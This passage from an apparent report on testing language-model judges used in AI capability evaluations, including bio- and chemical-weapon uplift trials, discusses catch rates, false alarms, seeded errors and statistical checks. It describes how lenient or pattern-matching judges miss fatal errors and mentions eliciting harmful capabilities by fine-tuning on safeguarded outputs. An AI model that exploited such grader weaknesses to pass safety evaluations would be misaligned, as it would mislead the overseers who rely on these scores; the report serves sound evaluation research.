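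Pencharz and colleagues report that their automated scores correlated strongly with experts' scores after several rounds of changes to the rubric and prompt. The judge could still be lenient, because if it gave every plan two points too many, its scores would correlate perfectly with the experts' scores. Each new task also requires redoing most of the work on the rubric. And since the rubric has to list every valid approach, the judge will wrongly give a low score to a plan that uses an unlisted one.

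### RAND's two studies

RAND, a US research organisation, has published two studies of automated grading in biology. In the first, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to score the answers of 11 models, including protocols for common laboratory techniques. Early checks suggested that the judge matched human experts, but Persaud and colleagues wrote that only a more rigorous study could establish how accurate it was.

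They also wanted to improve how their rubrics handled clarity and the order of steps. Order matters in a conjunctive task because a plan can contain every item on a list and still fail if two are in the wrong order.

The second study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), reused 48 biology answers from the first project. Three biologists with doctorates had graded them, using a separate list of 1 to 22 items for each question. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old open model, wrote the answers. The five judges, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were probably all stronger, so good results on these answers provide little evidence about how a weaker judge would grade a frontier model.

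Dev and colleagues compared several ways of giving a judge its instructions. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for a score. Another, called criteria decomposition, has a model split the rubric into smaller criteria with weights, which the judge scores separately. They measured accuracy by how far the judge's score was from the experts' score on average, as a share of the scale:

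average error = average of |judge's score − experts' score| / length of the scale

Dev and colleagues compared a single rubric with decomposition on two sets of texts, and the single rubric had a lower average error for every judge on both. On school essays, the average error was 12% to 14% with the single rubric and 14% to 18% with decomposition. On a test of whether models had complied with harmful requests, it was 10% to 15% with the single rubric and 20% to 39% with decomposition.

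For biology, they compared the single rubric with a method in which the judge checks one item at a time and adds up the results. They did not try decomposition there. The table shows the average error in grading the 48 written answers and a second set, made up of logs of models carrying out biology tasks with software.

| Judge | Written answers: single rubric / item by item | Task logs: single rubric / item by item |
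|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% / 14.4% | 3.8% / 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% / 14.6% | 4.5% / 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% / 13.6% | 4.1% / 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% / 14.8% | 10.5% / 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% / 15.5% | 6.0% / 8.1% |

On the written answers, checking item by item helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models may struggle to apply many criteria at once. But except for Haiku's, the differences on these answers are small enough to be due to chance. On the task logs, all five judges had lower error with the single rubric.

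RAND recommends the single rubric as the default. For conjunctive tasks, this recommendation is not evidence against checklists in general, because both alternatives added up points, so a missing critical item only lowered the total. Dev and colleagues did not test a checklist that rejects the plan when any critical item fails.

They also had three research assistants, who had taken introductory college biology at most, grade the 48 answers. The assistants' average error was 18.7%, versus 12.0% for GPT-4.1. After an adjustment for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. If people with so little training came this close to the experts, much of the task may have been matching answers against a list. Lin's cheap judges also did well when they had the official answer. Neither result shows that a judge could find a flaw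 that isn't on its list.

### How a low average error can hide fatal mistakes

An average error weights every point on the scale equally, but an assessor with a pass mark cares mostly about whether a plan passes. On the institute's scale, a judge that gives 6 to a plan worth 10 is four points off but correctly accepts it. A judge that gives 5 to a plan worth 4 is only one point off, but it accepts a plan that should fail.

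Most plans in a test may also be easy to grade. Suppose that experts score 100 plans from 0 to 10. Ten are sound, 85 are obviously poor, and 5 look good but contain one fatal error, so the experts give each of those five a 2. A judge matches the experts exactly on the first 95 plans and gives the other five an 8. Its average error is

(5 × 6) / (100 × 10) = 3%

This error is lower than any in the table above, yet the judge accepted all five plans with a hidden fatal error, so a third of the 15 plans it accepted would fail. Its overall catch rate still looks excellent, at 94% (85 of 90), because most of the flawed plans were obviously poor.

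A second judge might score every plan one point too low. Its average error would be 10%, more than three times the first judge's, but it would reject all five of those plans and accept a sound plan that deserved an 8. An assessor who chose between the judges by average error would pick the first, which is the worse judge.

RAND's results appear to include an example of how forgiving this measure is. Dev and colleagues also tried DSPy, software that automatically rewrites a judge's prompt. With the rewritten prompts, four of the five judges had exactly the same average error on the task logs, 18.8%. The statistics comparing each of the four with a baseline judge also matched to four decimal places. The simplest explanation is that all four gave every log the same score. If so, they ignored what they were grading and were still within a fifth of the scale on average.

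If experts often disagree, a judge can reach "parity with experts" by agreeing with each of them as closely as they agree with each other, and still accept many plans that would fail. Parity is more informative if the experts agree and the comparison includes enough plausible plans with fatal errors.

### How developers grade such tasks

Some developers still have people grade the most serious tests. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric, and Anthropic reported the number of critical failures separately from the score.

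The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that the groups had 8 to 10 participants and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. In July 2025, it listed no such trial for the other six developers it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

*Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a later trial in which the control group averaged 27% of the available marks and the highest-scoring group averaged 68%. Participants who used Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

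Even this figure doesn't show how many plans had no critical failures. If failures were scattered at random, with an average of 4.3 per plan, about 1.4% of plans would have none. The share without any could be much higher if failures were concentrated in the worst plans.

According to *CB Threat Models*, from the same site, expert graders in another trial found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and credible in practice. The page also reports that the model couldn't tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Such a model shouldn't judge these plans alone, and there is no reason to expect a weaker one to do better.

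Developers use automated grading alongside human trials. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers human trials, automated tests and expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model directly. The notes on Mythos Preview list long-form virology tasks among the automated tests, with scores between 0.79 and 1.00 for the models compared. With scores this close to the maximum, even a moderately lenient grader could make a model appear to have mastered a task.

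OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a set of long-form biology questions with detailed rubrics and a model that grades the answers. The paper also includes World-Class Biology, a set of 70 open questions on knowledge that few experts have. Graders use a rubric to mark the answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has since run a test of that name on a pre-release model and compared the results with human experts' scores.

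Comparing the model's score with the experts' scores doesn't show whether the judge graded either correctly. Judges grading code tended to overrate programs written by models and underrate programs written by people. A similar bias here would exaggerate the model's lead.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compares automated grades with those of chemical-weapons specialists on the same answers. Rubric grading agreed with the specialists on 75% of response pairs, and comparison with a calibration response agreed on 88%. Always preferring the longer response agreed on 72%. Because these figures measure agreement on pairs of responses, they don't show what share of critical errors a judge catches.

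Because a judge's accuracy varies so much between tasks, a reader of a system card should look for a check of the particular judge behind each automated score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in its proposed reporting standard. An expert-graded trial elsewhere in the same card does not replace it.

Such checks take up the time of the same few specialists needed for the trials. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of its latest model with different safeguards. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, warns that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical risks. It urges Anthropic to recruit more, but says expert grading may become impractical as models improve. It also criticises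 the company for developing no new automated tests for its higher risk threshold since at least late May.

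## Testing a judge before relying on it

Few specialists can grade hazardous plans, so an assessor has to make good use of the time they spend checking a judge. A solve probe can narrow the choice of judges beforehand, but only a test on outputs with known errors gives a catch rate. The test has five steps:

1. Collect outputs from the generator that the judge will grade, on the same kind of task. Take all of them or a random sample. A sample of accepted outputs, like the one in the petunia check, cannot give a catch rate.
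2. Have at least two experts mark the critical errors in each output, working separately and without seeing any judge's verdicts. For each error, they record the step, the fault and why it makes the whole output fail.
3. Add matched sound outputs, which means outputs by the same generator, for the same tasks and of about the same length. If the generator wrote too few, an expert can correct some flawed ones, changing as little as possible.
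4. Run the judge blind, with the prompt and settings it will have in real use. Shuffle the outputs, grade each one in a separate conversation, and don't reveal how many are flawed.
5. Report the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, each with its margin of error.

Matching flawed and sound outputs on features such as length prevents a judge from scoring well for the wrong reason. If the flawed outputs were all longer, a judge that gave long outputs lower scores would appear to detect errors. Corrected outputs may also stand out because of the expert's wording. The expert can hide this difference by rewording some flawed outputs without removing their errors.

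### Getting reliable labels

Expert labels take a lot of work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five sets of worked answers with expert-checked errors, in subjects from medicine to programming. For the medical set, GPT-4 answered 319 exam questions and two clinicians reviewed each answer, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their results. In another set, two reviewers disagreed on 20% of the sentences in arguments about surgery.

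Leaving out disputed items makes the labels more reliable but probably removes some of the hardest cases, so judges may appear better than they are. An assessor can ask a third expert to settle the disputes, then report results with and without those items. For the programming set, Recchia and colleagues also required reviewers who called a program faulty to supply an input that made it fail. Similarly, an expert who marks an error in a plan can name the measurement or reference that would confirm it.

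Experts also need to review outputs without hints about how many are flawed. Partway through the medical reviews, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 had answered only about 20% of these questions correctly. The clinician who reviewed the whole set agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the questions before the hint and 58% after it. The hint was accurate and brought this clinician closer to the official answers, but an assessor testing a new generator doesn't know the true share of flawed outputs and could mislead the experts with a wrong hint.

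### Seeded or natural errors?

In use, a judge will face natural errors, but strong generators make few of them and experts may overlook some. Seeded errors, which are introduced deliberately, are easy to produce in large numbers. *FindTheFlaws* has both kinds. The medical answers contain natural errors made by GPT-4. For a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 deliberately drafted flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert.

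The table gives the percentage of flawed answers each judge caught, then the percentage of sound answers it rejected.

| Judge | Natural errors in medicine: caught / false alarms | Seeded errors in science: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 / 0 | 68 / 46 |
| GPT-4o | 48 / 2 | 75 / 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 / 6 | 96 / 62 |
| o3-mini | 78 / 0 | 96 / 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 / 5 | 92 / 42 |

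Every judge caught a larger share of the seeded errors, but this doesn't establish that seeded errors are easier to catch. The judges also rejected far more of the sound science solutions, and all five had a lower balanced accuracy in science than in medicine, so they were stricter in science but no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. The subjects also differ, and Recchia and colleagues chose mostly medical questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Determining whether seeded errors are easier would require a test with both kinds of error in the same generator's outputs.

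Until then, an assessor should measure the main catch rate on natural errors and use seeded errors to find out which kinds the judge misses. A catch rate that combined the two would depend on how many of each the assessor happened to include.

### Does the judge read the steps?

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) used seeded errors to find out what judges rely on. CoT-Pass@k measures mathematical ability by counting a solution only if the answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Its developers had defended their choice of judge by showing that it agreed with larger ones. That is weak evidence, because the judges would also agree if they all looked only at the final answer.

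Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen models to problems from English, Turkish and Portuguese tests. A script made four damaged copies of each:

- The first copy had one wrong number in the middle of the reasoning, but the final answer was still right.
- The second lacked the last quarter of the reasoning, with the right answer put back at the end.
- The third had a wrong final answer after undamaged reasoning.
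- The fourth had the same wrong number wherever the right answer had appeared, so the reasoning and the final answer agreed.

Three judges each graded every version three times, and the majority grade counted. R1-distill, an 8-billion-parameter model, is the judge that CoT-Pass@k specifies. The table shows the percentage of solutions accepted.

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill |
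|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| Wrong number in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter missing | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Wrong final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

The wrong number in the middle of a solution had no detectable effect on any judge. V4-Flash rejected about 7% of those copies and about 7% of the undamaged solutions, but it rejected 82% of the copies with only a wrong final answer. An assessor who had seeded only one of these errors would have reported a catch rate of 7% or 82%, depending on which one they chose.

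V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 both accepted more wrong solutions when the wrong answer was put throughout the solution than when only the last line was changed, even though the first edit damages more of the solution. They seem to have relied heavily on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill did not follow this pattern and accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases. A strong generator's errors tend to be consistent with the text around them, so a realistic seeded error should carry through to later steps. For example, if an assessor adds a train that doesn't run on Sundays to a Sunday itinerary, the later connections should fit that train's arrival time.

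The size of the error matters too. When the wrong answer appeared throughout, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of the copies whose answer was within 1% of the right one, but only 26% of those whose answer was more than double the right one.

These results cover only mathematics, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each wrong intermediate number affected later steps. Since the final answer was right, a judge could reasonably treat some of these errors as slips. That is harder to justify in a plan, because the person carrying it out may use the wrong number.

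The audit also shows why an assessor should decide beforehand how to count runs that end without a verdict. R1-distill gave no verdict in 16.5% of its runs, and the majority vote ignored those runs. R1-distill accepted 90% of undamaged solutions under the majority vote, but only 36% under a stricter rule that required three approvals and counted a missing verdict as a rejection.

### Did the judge find the right error?

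In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how often judges reject a flawed output but blame the wrong step. They started with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step of each so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones. Three judges had to name the faulty step or say that there was none, and also graded the original solutions.

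| Judge | Flawed solutions rejected | Faulty step named correctly | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Each judge named the wrong step in 28% to 37% of its correct rejections. About four in five correct rejections named a step within two steps of the faulty one, so some of these mistakes were near misses. But the judges also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the sound solutions, so many of the other correct rejections were probably false alarms on solutions that happened to be flawed.

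These judges caught many more errors in the middle of a solution than the judges in the CoT-Pass@k audit did, partly because they rejected far more solutions of every kind. The solutions were also much shorter, with a median of 13 steps, and the model that seeded the errors had instructions to break the logic, whereas the script in the audit only changed a number.

When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps instead of rewriting steps, the judges still rated the completeness of the reasoning at about 3 out of 4 on average. A seeded test for plans should therefore include missing steps as well as wrong ones.

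*FindTheFlaws* also shows that a judge can reject an output without finding its error. On the science questions, GPT-4o rejected 74.9% of the flawed solutions but identified the error that experts had marked in only 41.0%. The peer-reviewed version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) added newer judges, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the best judge identified the marked error in 69.1%.

Not all of that difference is luck. Even when o3 could compare the flawed solution with a correct one, its description of the first error matched the experts' in only 78.5% of cases. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, and it may have wrongly marked some matches as mismatches.

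If a judge rejects a flawed output for the wrong reason, an assessor should still treat the rejection as luck. A judge that rejects half of all outputs at random will reject about half of the flawed ones without detecting any errors. If the assessor later makes that judge more lenient to reduce false alarms, it will also reject fewer of the flawed outputs.

To separate luck from detection, the assessor can have the judge name the one fault that it considers most serious, and then score each flawed output like this:

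- The judge gets 1 point if it rejects the output and the fault it names is a critical error that the experts marked.
- It gets 0 points if it accepts the output or rejects it for any other reason.
- If it names a fault that nobody marked, the experts check it without knowing which judge raised it. If the fault is real and critical, they add it to the marks and rescore every judge.

The confirmed catch rate is the number of points divided by the number of flawed outputs. For GPT-4.1 in *C2-Faith*, it would be 57.6% instead of 89.3%. The judge may name only one fault because a long list of vague objections would often include the right one by accident. An expert can decide whether the fault matches by asking whether correcting it would also remove the marked error. If the itinerary fails because the 14:10 doesn't run on Sundays, a judge that rejects it because of a ten-minute change that is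 actually long enough gets no point.

A judge's reasons are hard to check. For the programming set, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write arguments for and against each program, and reviewers found problems in half of the arguments that supported the correct verdict. In the 2026 version, the best model identified the marked problem in 40% of such arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. A short answer that names one step and one fault is easier to check than a long explanation.

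The ordinary catch rate is still worth reporting because rejecting a flawed plan keeps it out of the accepted total, even if the rejection was lucky. The confirmed rate is a better guide to how the judge will perform on unseen outputs.

### How many outputs are enough?

Suppose a judge misses 12 of 30 flawed outputs. Its measured miss rate is 40%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. The Wilson interval, which Taşaltı and colleagues also used, gives a range of plausible values:

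(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a judge misses 12 of 30 flawed outputs (40%), the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 25% to 58%. With a test this small, an assessor cannot tell a judge that misses a quarter of critical errors from one that misses more than half.

Showing that a judge's miss rate is low takes many flawed outputs. A judge with a 5% miss rate would catch all of n flawed outputs with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So if a judge catches all 59 of 59 flawed outputs, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is under 5%. If the assessor decides beforehand to allow one miss, the same claim requires 93 flawed outputs. Claiming a miss rate under 1% requires 299 flawed outputs with no misses.

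A good judge can easily fail such a test. A judge with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 errors. If it fails, the assessor should not keep repeating the test until the judge passes, because a judge with a 5% miss rate would also pass eventually.

Only flawed outputs count towards these numbers, and a strong generator produces few of them. If 10% of its outputs are flawed, experts would have to read about 590 to find 59. At 90 minutes each, the average in *Hard2Verify*, that would take one expert about 885 hours. Testing on 59 seeded errors would require less reading, but would support a claim only about errors of the seeded kind. Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate sample of sound outputs, and the same calculations apply.

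The calculations also assume that the outputs are independent. Five plans for the same task may all contain the same mistake, and a judge that misses it once will probably miss it every time. A common correction divides the number of outputs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of outputs per task and r is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. With five flawed outputs from each of 12 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 outputs provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. Testing more tasks with fewer outputs each would make better use of the experts' time.

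An assessor comparing two judges should give both the same outputs and look at the ones on which they disagree. Suppose that judge A catches eight flawed outputs that judge B misses, and B catches two that A misses. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that A is better.

### When to test again

A catch rate applies only to one judge, one generator and one kind of task. Because catch rates tend to fall as generators get stronger, a test on last year's outputs will probably overstate how well the judge does now.

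Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, studied this problem in judges trained specifically for grading. They sorted generators into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. They then trained three open models as judges, using three training methods. Each judge saw pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one.

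All nine judges trained on the weaker group's solutions did worse on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training them instead on the stronger group's solutions improved accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Of the nine judges trained on the stronger solutions, eight did better on those solutions than on the weaker ones. The losses therefore seem to come mainly from a mismatch between the solutions the judges were trained on and those they graded, not simply from stronger solutions being harder to judge. Singh and colleagues tested only trained judges comparing pairs of solutions in mathematics, so the losses could be larger or smaller for a general-purpose judge that accepts or rejects plans.

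In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points. An assessor should therefore test a trained judge on new tasks. This also makes sense for a judge whose prompt or rubric the assessor has adjusted, because the adjustments may work only on the tasks used to develop them. Keeping the test set private stops future judges from training on it.

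What the assessor has to repeat depends on what has changed:

- For a new generator, or a new version of the old one, the assessor needs new outputs and new expert marks.
- For a new kind of task, the assessor needs a new test set, even if the judge and the generator are the same.
- After a change to the judge, its prompt, its rubric, its reasoning settings or its pass mark, the assessor can rerun the old test set if the generator and tasks are the same. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. On 31 July 2026, the name that Taşaltı and colleagues had used to reach V4-Flash switched to retrained versions.
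- If the judge's acceptance rate shifts for no known reason, the assessor should rerun the old test set and have experts check some recent outputs.

A small retest can detect a large decline. Suppose a judge missed 10% of flawed outputs in its original test, and the assessor retests it on 30 new ones. If its true miss rate is still 10%, the judge has less than a 3% chance of missing seven or more. If the rate has risen to 40%, that chance is about 98%. Seven or more misses would be a good reason to stop using the judge until a full test is done, but fewer than seven would not rule out a smaller decline.

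### Separating the judge's effect from the generator's

After several rounds of testing, an assessor may have expert and judge scores for more than one generator. A new generator may score higher because its plans are better or because the judge is more lenient towards them. UK AISI's *Skewed Score* describes a statistical method for separating these effects. The method models each score as a function of who graded the output and of the output's properties, such as its length and which model generated it.

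The scores in this example are invented:

| Grader | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | 6 |
| Judge | 5 | 9 |

According to the judge, the newer generator is 4 points better, but the experts' scores differ by only 2. The judge's score for the newer generator breaks down into four parts:

9 = 4 (experts' score for the older generator) + 2 (real improvement) + 1 (judge's general leniency) + 2 (extra leniency towards the newer generator)

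If the judge scored both generators 1 point too high, the difference between their scores would still be correct. The extra 2 points are more serious because they make the improvement look twice as large as it is. They could come from the newer generator's style or from longer outputs, and the statistical model can include output length as a separate effect.

UK AISI uses Bayesian generalised linear models, which combine such effects and give a range of plausible values for each one. "Generalised" means the models also work for results other than ordinary scores, such as which of two responses a grader prefers. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the models usually add the effects on a log-odds scale, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of acceptance to the chance of rejection.

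A statistical model can separate the judge's leniency from improvement in the generator only if the experts' and judge's grades overlap. If experts graded only the older generator and the judge graded only the newer one, higher scores for the newer generator could have either cause, and no calculation could determine which. The assessor should therefore have experts grade some outputs from every generator, including the newest.

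To test whether the judge catches critical errors, an assessor could add a term to the statistical model for whether experts marked a critical error in the output, and let its effect differ between generators. The statistical model would then estimate the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate for each generator. It would also show how uncertain those estimates are when experts have found only a few flawed outputs from the newest generator.

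## Improving a weak judge with references, prompts and panels

If a judge misses too many critical errors in a test, an assessor can give it more information, change its instructions or have several judges vote. More information often helps most, because a judge cannot detect that a plan contradicts a timetable it was not given.

### Giving the judge the source

The house-extension example near the start of this report comes from an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues changed only what the judge saw. The most important input was the source (the passages, article or instructions that the output was supposed to respect). They also varied whether the judge saw the question, a reference answer or a list of requirements, and tried shortened and irrelevant sources.

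They used seven public datasets. In four, people had labelled the errors in translations, news summaries, answers based on retrieved passages, and single claims. The other three relied on answer keys, automatic checks or ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers.

The clearest result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges had balanced accuracies between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The cheapest judge did far better with the document than the most expensive one did without it.

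The source did not help everywhere. It raised balanced accuracy by only about one point on summaries of long documents, and it made the judge worse at finding errors in translations out of English.

In a separate test on 166 answers to questions, giving the judge the source produced all of the improvement in finding errors, while giving it the list of requirements did most to reduce false alarms. Showing it the question did neither. Kumar and colleagues chose this breakdown after their planned analysis had failed, and they used a small model to decide whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. The benefit of the source depends on that matching step, because judges without the source complained about most of the text. When any complaint that quoted the faulty words counted as a catch, a judge without the source did about as well as one with it.

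The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors when it saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source. False alarms rose slightly with the shorter text. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms by about a seventh while barely reducing the number of errors found. Giving the judge a source that belonged to a different question raised false alarms by 69%.

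For the Sunday itinerary, the assessor would therefore put the relevant rows of the timetable in the prompt and have the judge cite a row for each objection. For a laboratory plan, the assessor might include data sheets or standard methods. But someone has to know which documents are relevant, and a judge that lacks the necessary knowledge may search for the wrong ones.

Documents also have to contain enough information to settle the question. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 755 questions about experimental solar cells. Some asked for one number from one paper, and others for the median of many results. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems based on Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, and about a fifth were correct.

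The table gives the percentage of wrong answers each judge caught, then the percentage of right answers it rejected.

| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved material | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89 / 31 | 91 / 33 | 99.9 / 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54 / 41 | 70 / 41 | 90 / 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 / 22 | 74 / 45 | 83 / 7 |

The retrieved material, mostly up to eight passages per question, left Opus's balanced accuracy unchanged at 79%. Eight passages are too few to work out the median of results from hundreds of papers. With this material, Qwen3-8B caught many more errors but also rejected twice as many right answers, so its balanced accuracy rose only from about 60% to 65%. When given the correct answer and a rule for how close a figure had to be, both small judges reached 87% to 88%, well above Opus without the correct answer.

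One of the six systems wrote database queries to find its answers. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and the system's answer. Seeing the queries and their results reduced this to 26.0%, because Opus could then notice mistakes such as using a mean instead of a median. When Opus was given the correct answer, it accepted 0.8% of the wrong ones.

### Expert reference answers

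Solar-cell figures are easy to compare with a key, but *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested references on longer answers that require expertise. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked solutions, each taking about an hour to write and check. Six models answered these and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, 200 in all. Three people marked each response, and any wrong part made the whole response wrong, as in a conjunctive task. The study left out the 14% of responses without a clear consensus.

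Five of the models then judged the responses in three ways: with no reference, with an answer they had written themselves, and with the human-written solution. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means the judge agrees with the experts no more often than it would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table separates the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong. Each cell gives κ with no reference, with the judge's own answer, and with the human-written solution.

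| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.65 |

Without a human-written solution, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Using their own answers as references did not consistently help, as expected from the limit on commit-first judging. With a human-written solution, even Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

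A correct reference answer can help a judge even if a model wrote it rather than an expert. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed, and 0.69 when they were given human-written solutions. It fell to 0.21 when they were given a solution that someone had edited to be wrong, so an unchecked reference can be worse than none. Of the 40 reference answers that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions, all written by GPT-4, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

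An expert may save some time by checking a model's draft solution instead of writing one, but only if the model can draft a correct solution. For the hardest tasks, where a weak judge most needs a reference, an expert may still have to write it.

### When there is more than one right answer

A plan, like a protocol, can differ from its reference and still work. For example, a judge given a reference itinerary through York may reject one through Leeds even if all the trains run.

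Kumar and colleagues found this problem with news summaries, since an article can have many good summaries. The same judge checked each summary sentence by sentence with four sets of material. The table gives percentages. The catch rate with only the reference is calculated from the other two figures in that row.

| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences caught | Sound sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
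|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 80 | 56.5 |
| The article | 84 | 31 | 76.9 |
| A reference summary | 95 | 85 | 55.2 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93 | 70 | 61.8 |

The reference summary alone did not help. Adding it to the article more than doubled the false alarms, probably because the judge treated true sentences as unsupported if the reference left them out. The reference did help on questions with a single correct answer, where the judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with only the question and answer, 85.2% with the source material and 91.9% with the reference answer. The result for summaries comes from one dataset and one judge, although two repeat runs gave almost the same figures.

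The article also lowered the catch rate, but only because the judge had rejected nearly everything without it.

In a capability assessment, a judge that rejects valid routes missing from its reference makes the generator look less capable than it is. The risk is greater with a frontier model, which may find a route the expert did not consider. The assessor could give the judge several reference plans and state that they are only examples. Alternatively, the expert could list what any working plan must achieve, without prescribing how, and supply reference answers only for narrow questions, such as whether the 14:10 runs on Sundays. Kumar and colleagues did not test these options on plans. An expert would still need to review any plan that meets the listed requirements by an unfamiliar route.

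### Prompts that look for different kinds of error

References and sources supply knowledge that a judge lacks, but a judge may also fail to use knowledge it already has. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik et al.) tests this by having models judge Olympiad proofs without a reference solution. It compares four open models, two versions of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3.5, with the frontier models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human experts had graded the proofs, most of them on a scale from 0 to 7, and only proofs with full marks counted as sound.

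Each judge graded every proof three times. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting, a gap of about 11 points. Self-consistency, the share of proofs on which all three verdicts matched, differed by up to 25 points between judges. A judge this inconsistent needs several runs per proof.

Nearly all of the gap in accuracy came from missed errors. On average, the open models' miss rate was 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while their false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues examined the misses and found two common patterns:

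- The judge repeated the flawed step in its own reasoning and approved it, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the prime-number problem.
- The judge silently repaired the proof. Where the proof left out a necessary argument, the judge supplied one itself and then accepted the proof as if the argument had been there.

A strict prompt that required checking every step brought most models' miss rates close to zero, but it also made them reject many sound proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by as much as 27.3 points.

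Naik and colleagues then looked for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the actual errors. GPT-5 Mini marked the errors in 140 flawed proofs, using correct proofs and marking rubrics. Claude Code, a programming assistant, wrote and revised prompts until almost every error had at least one prompt that exposed it.

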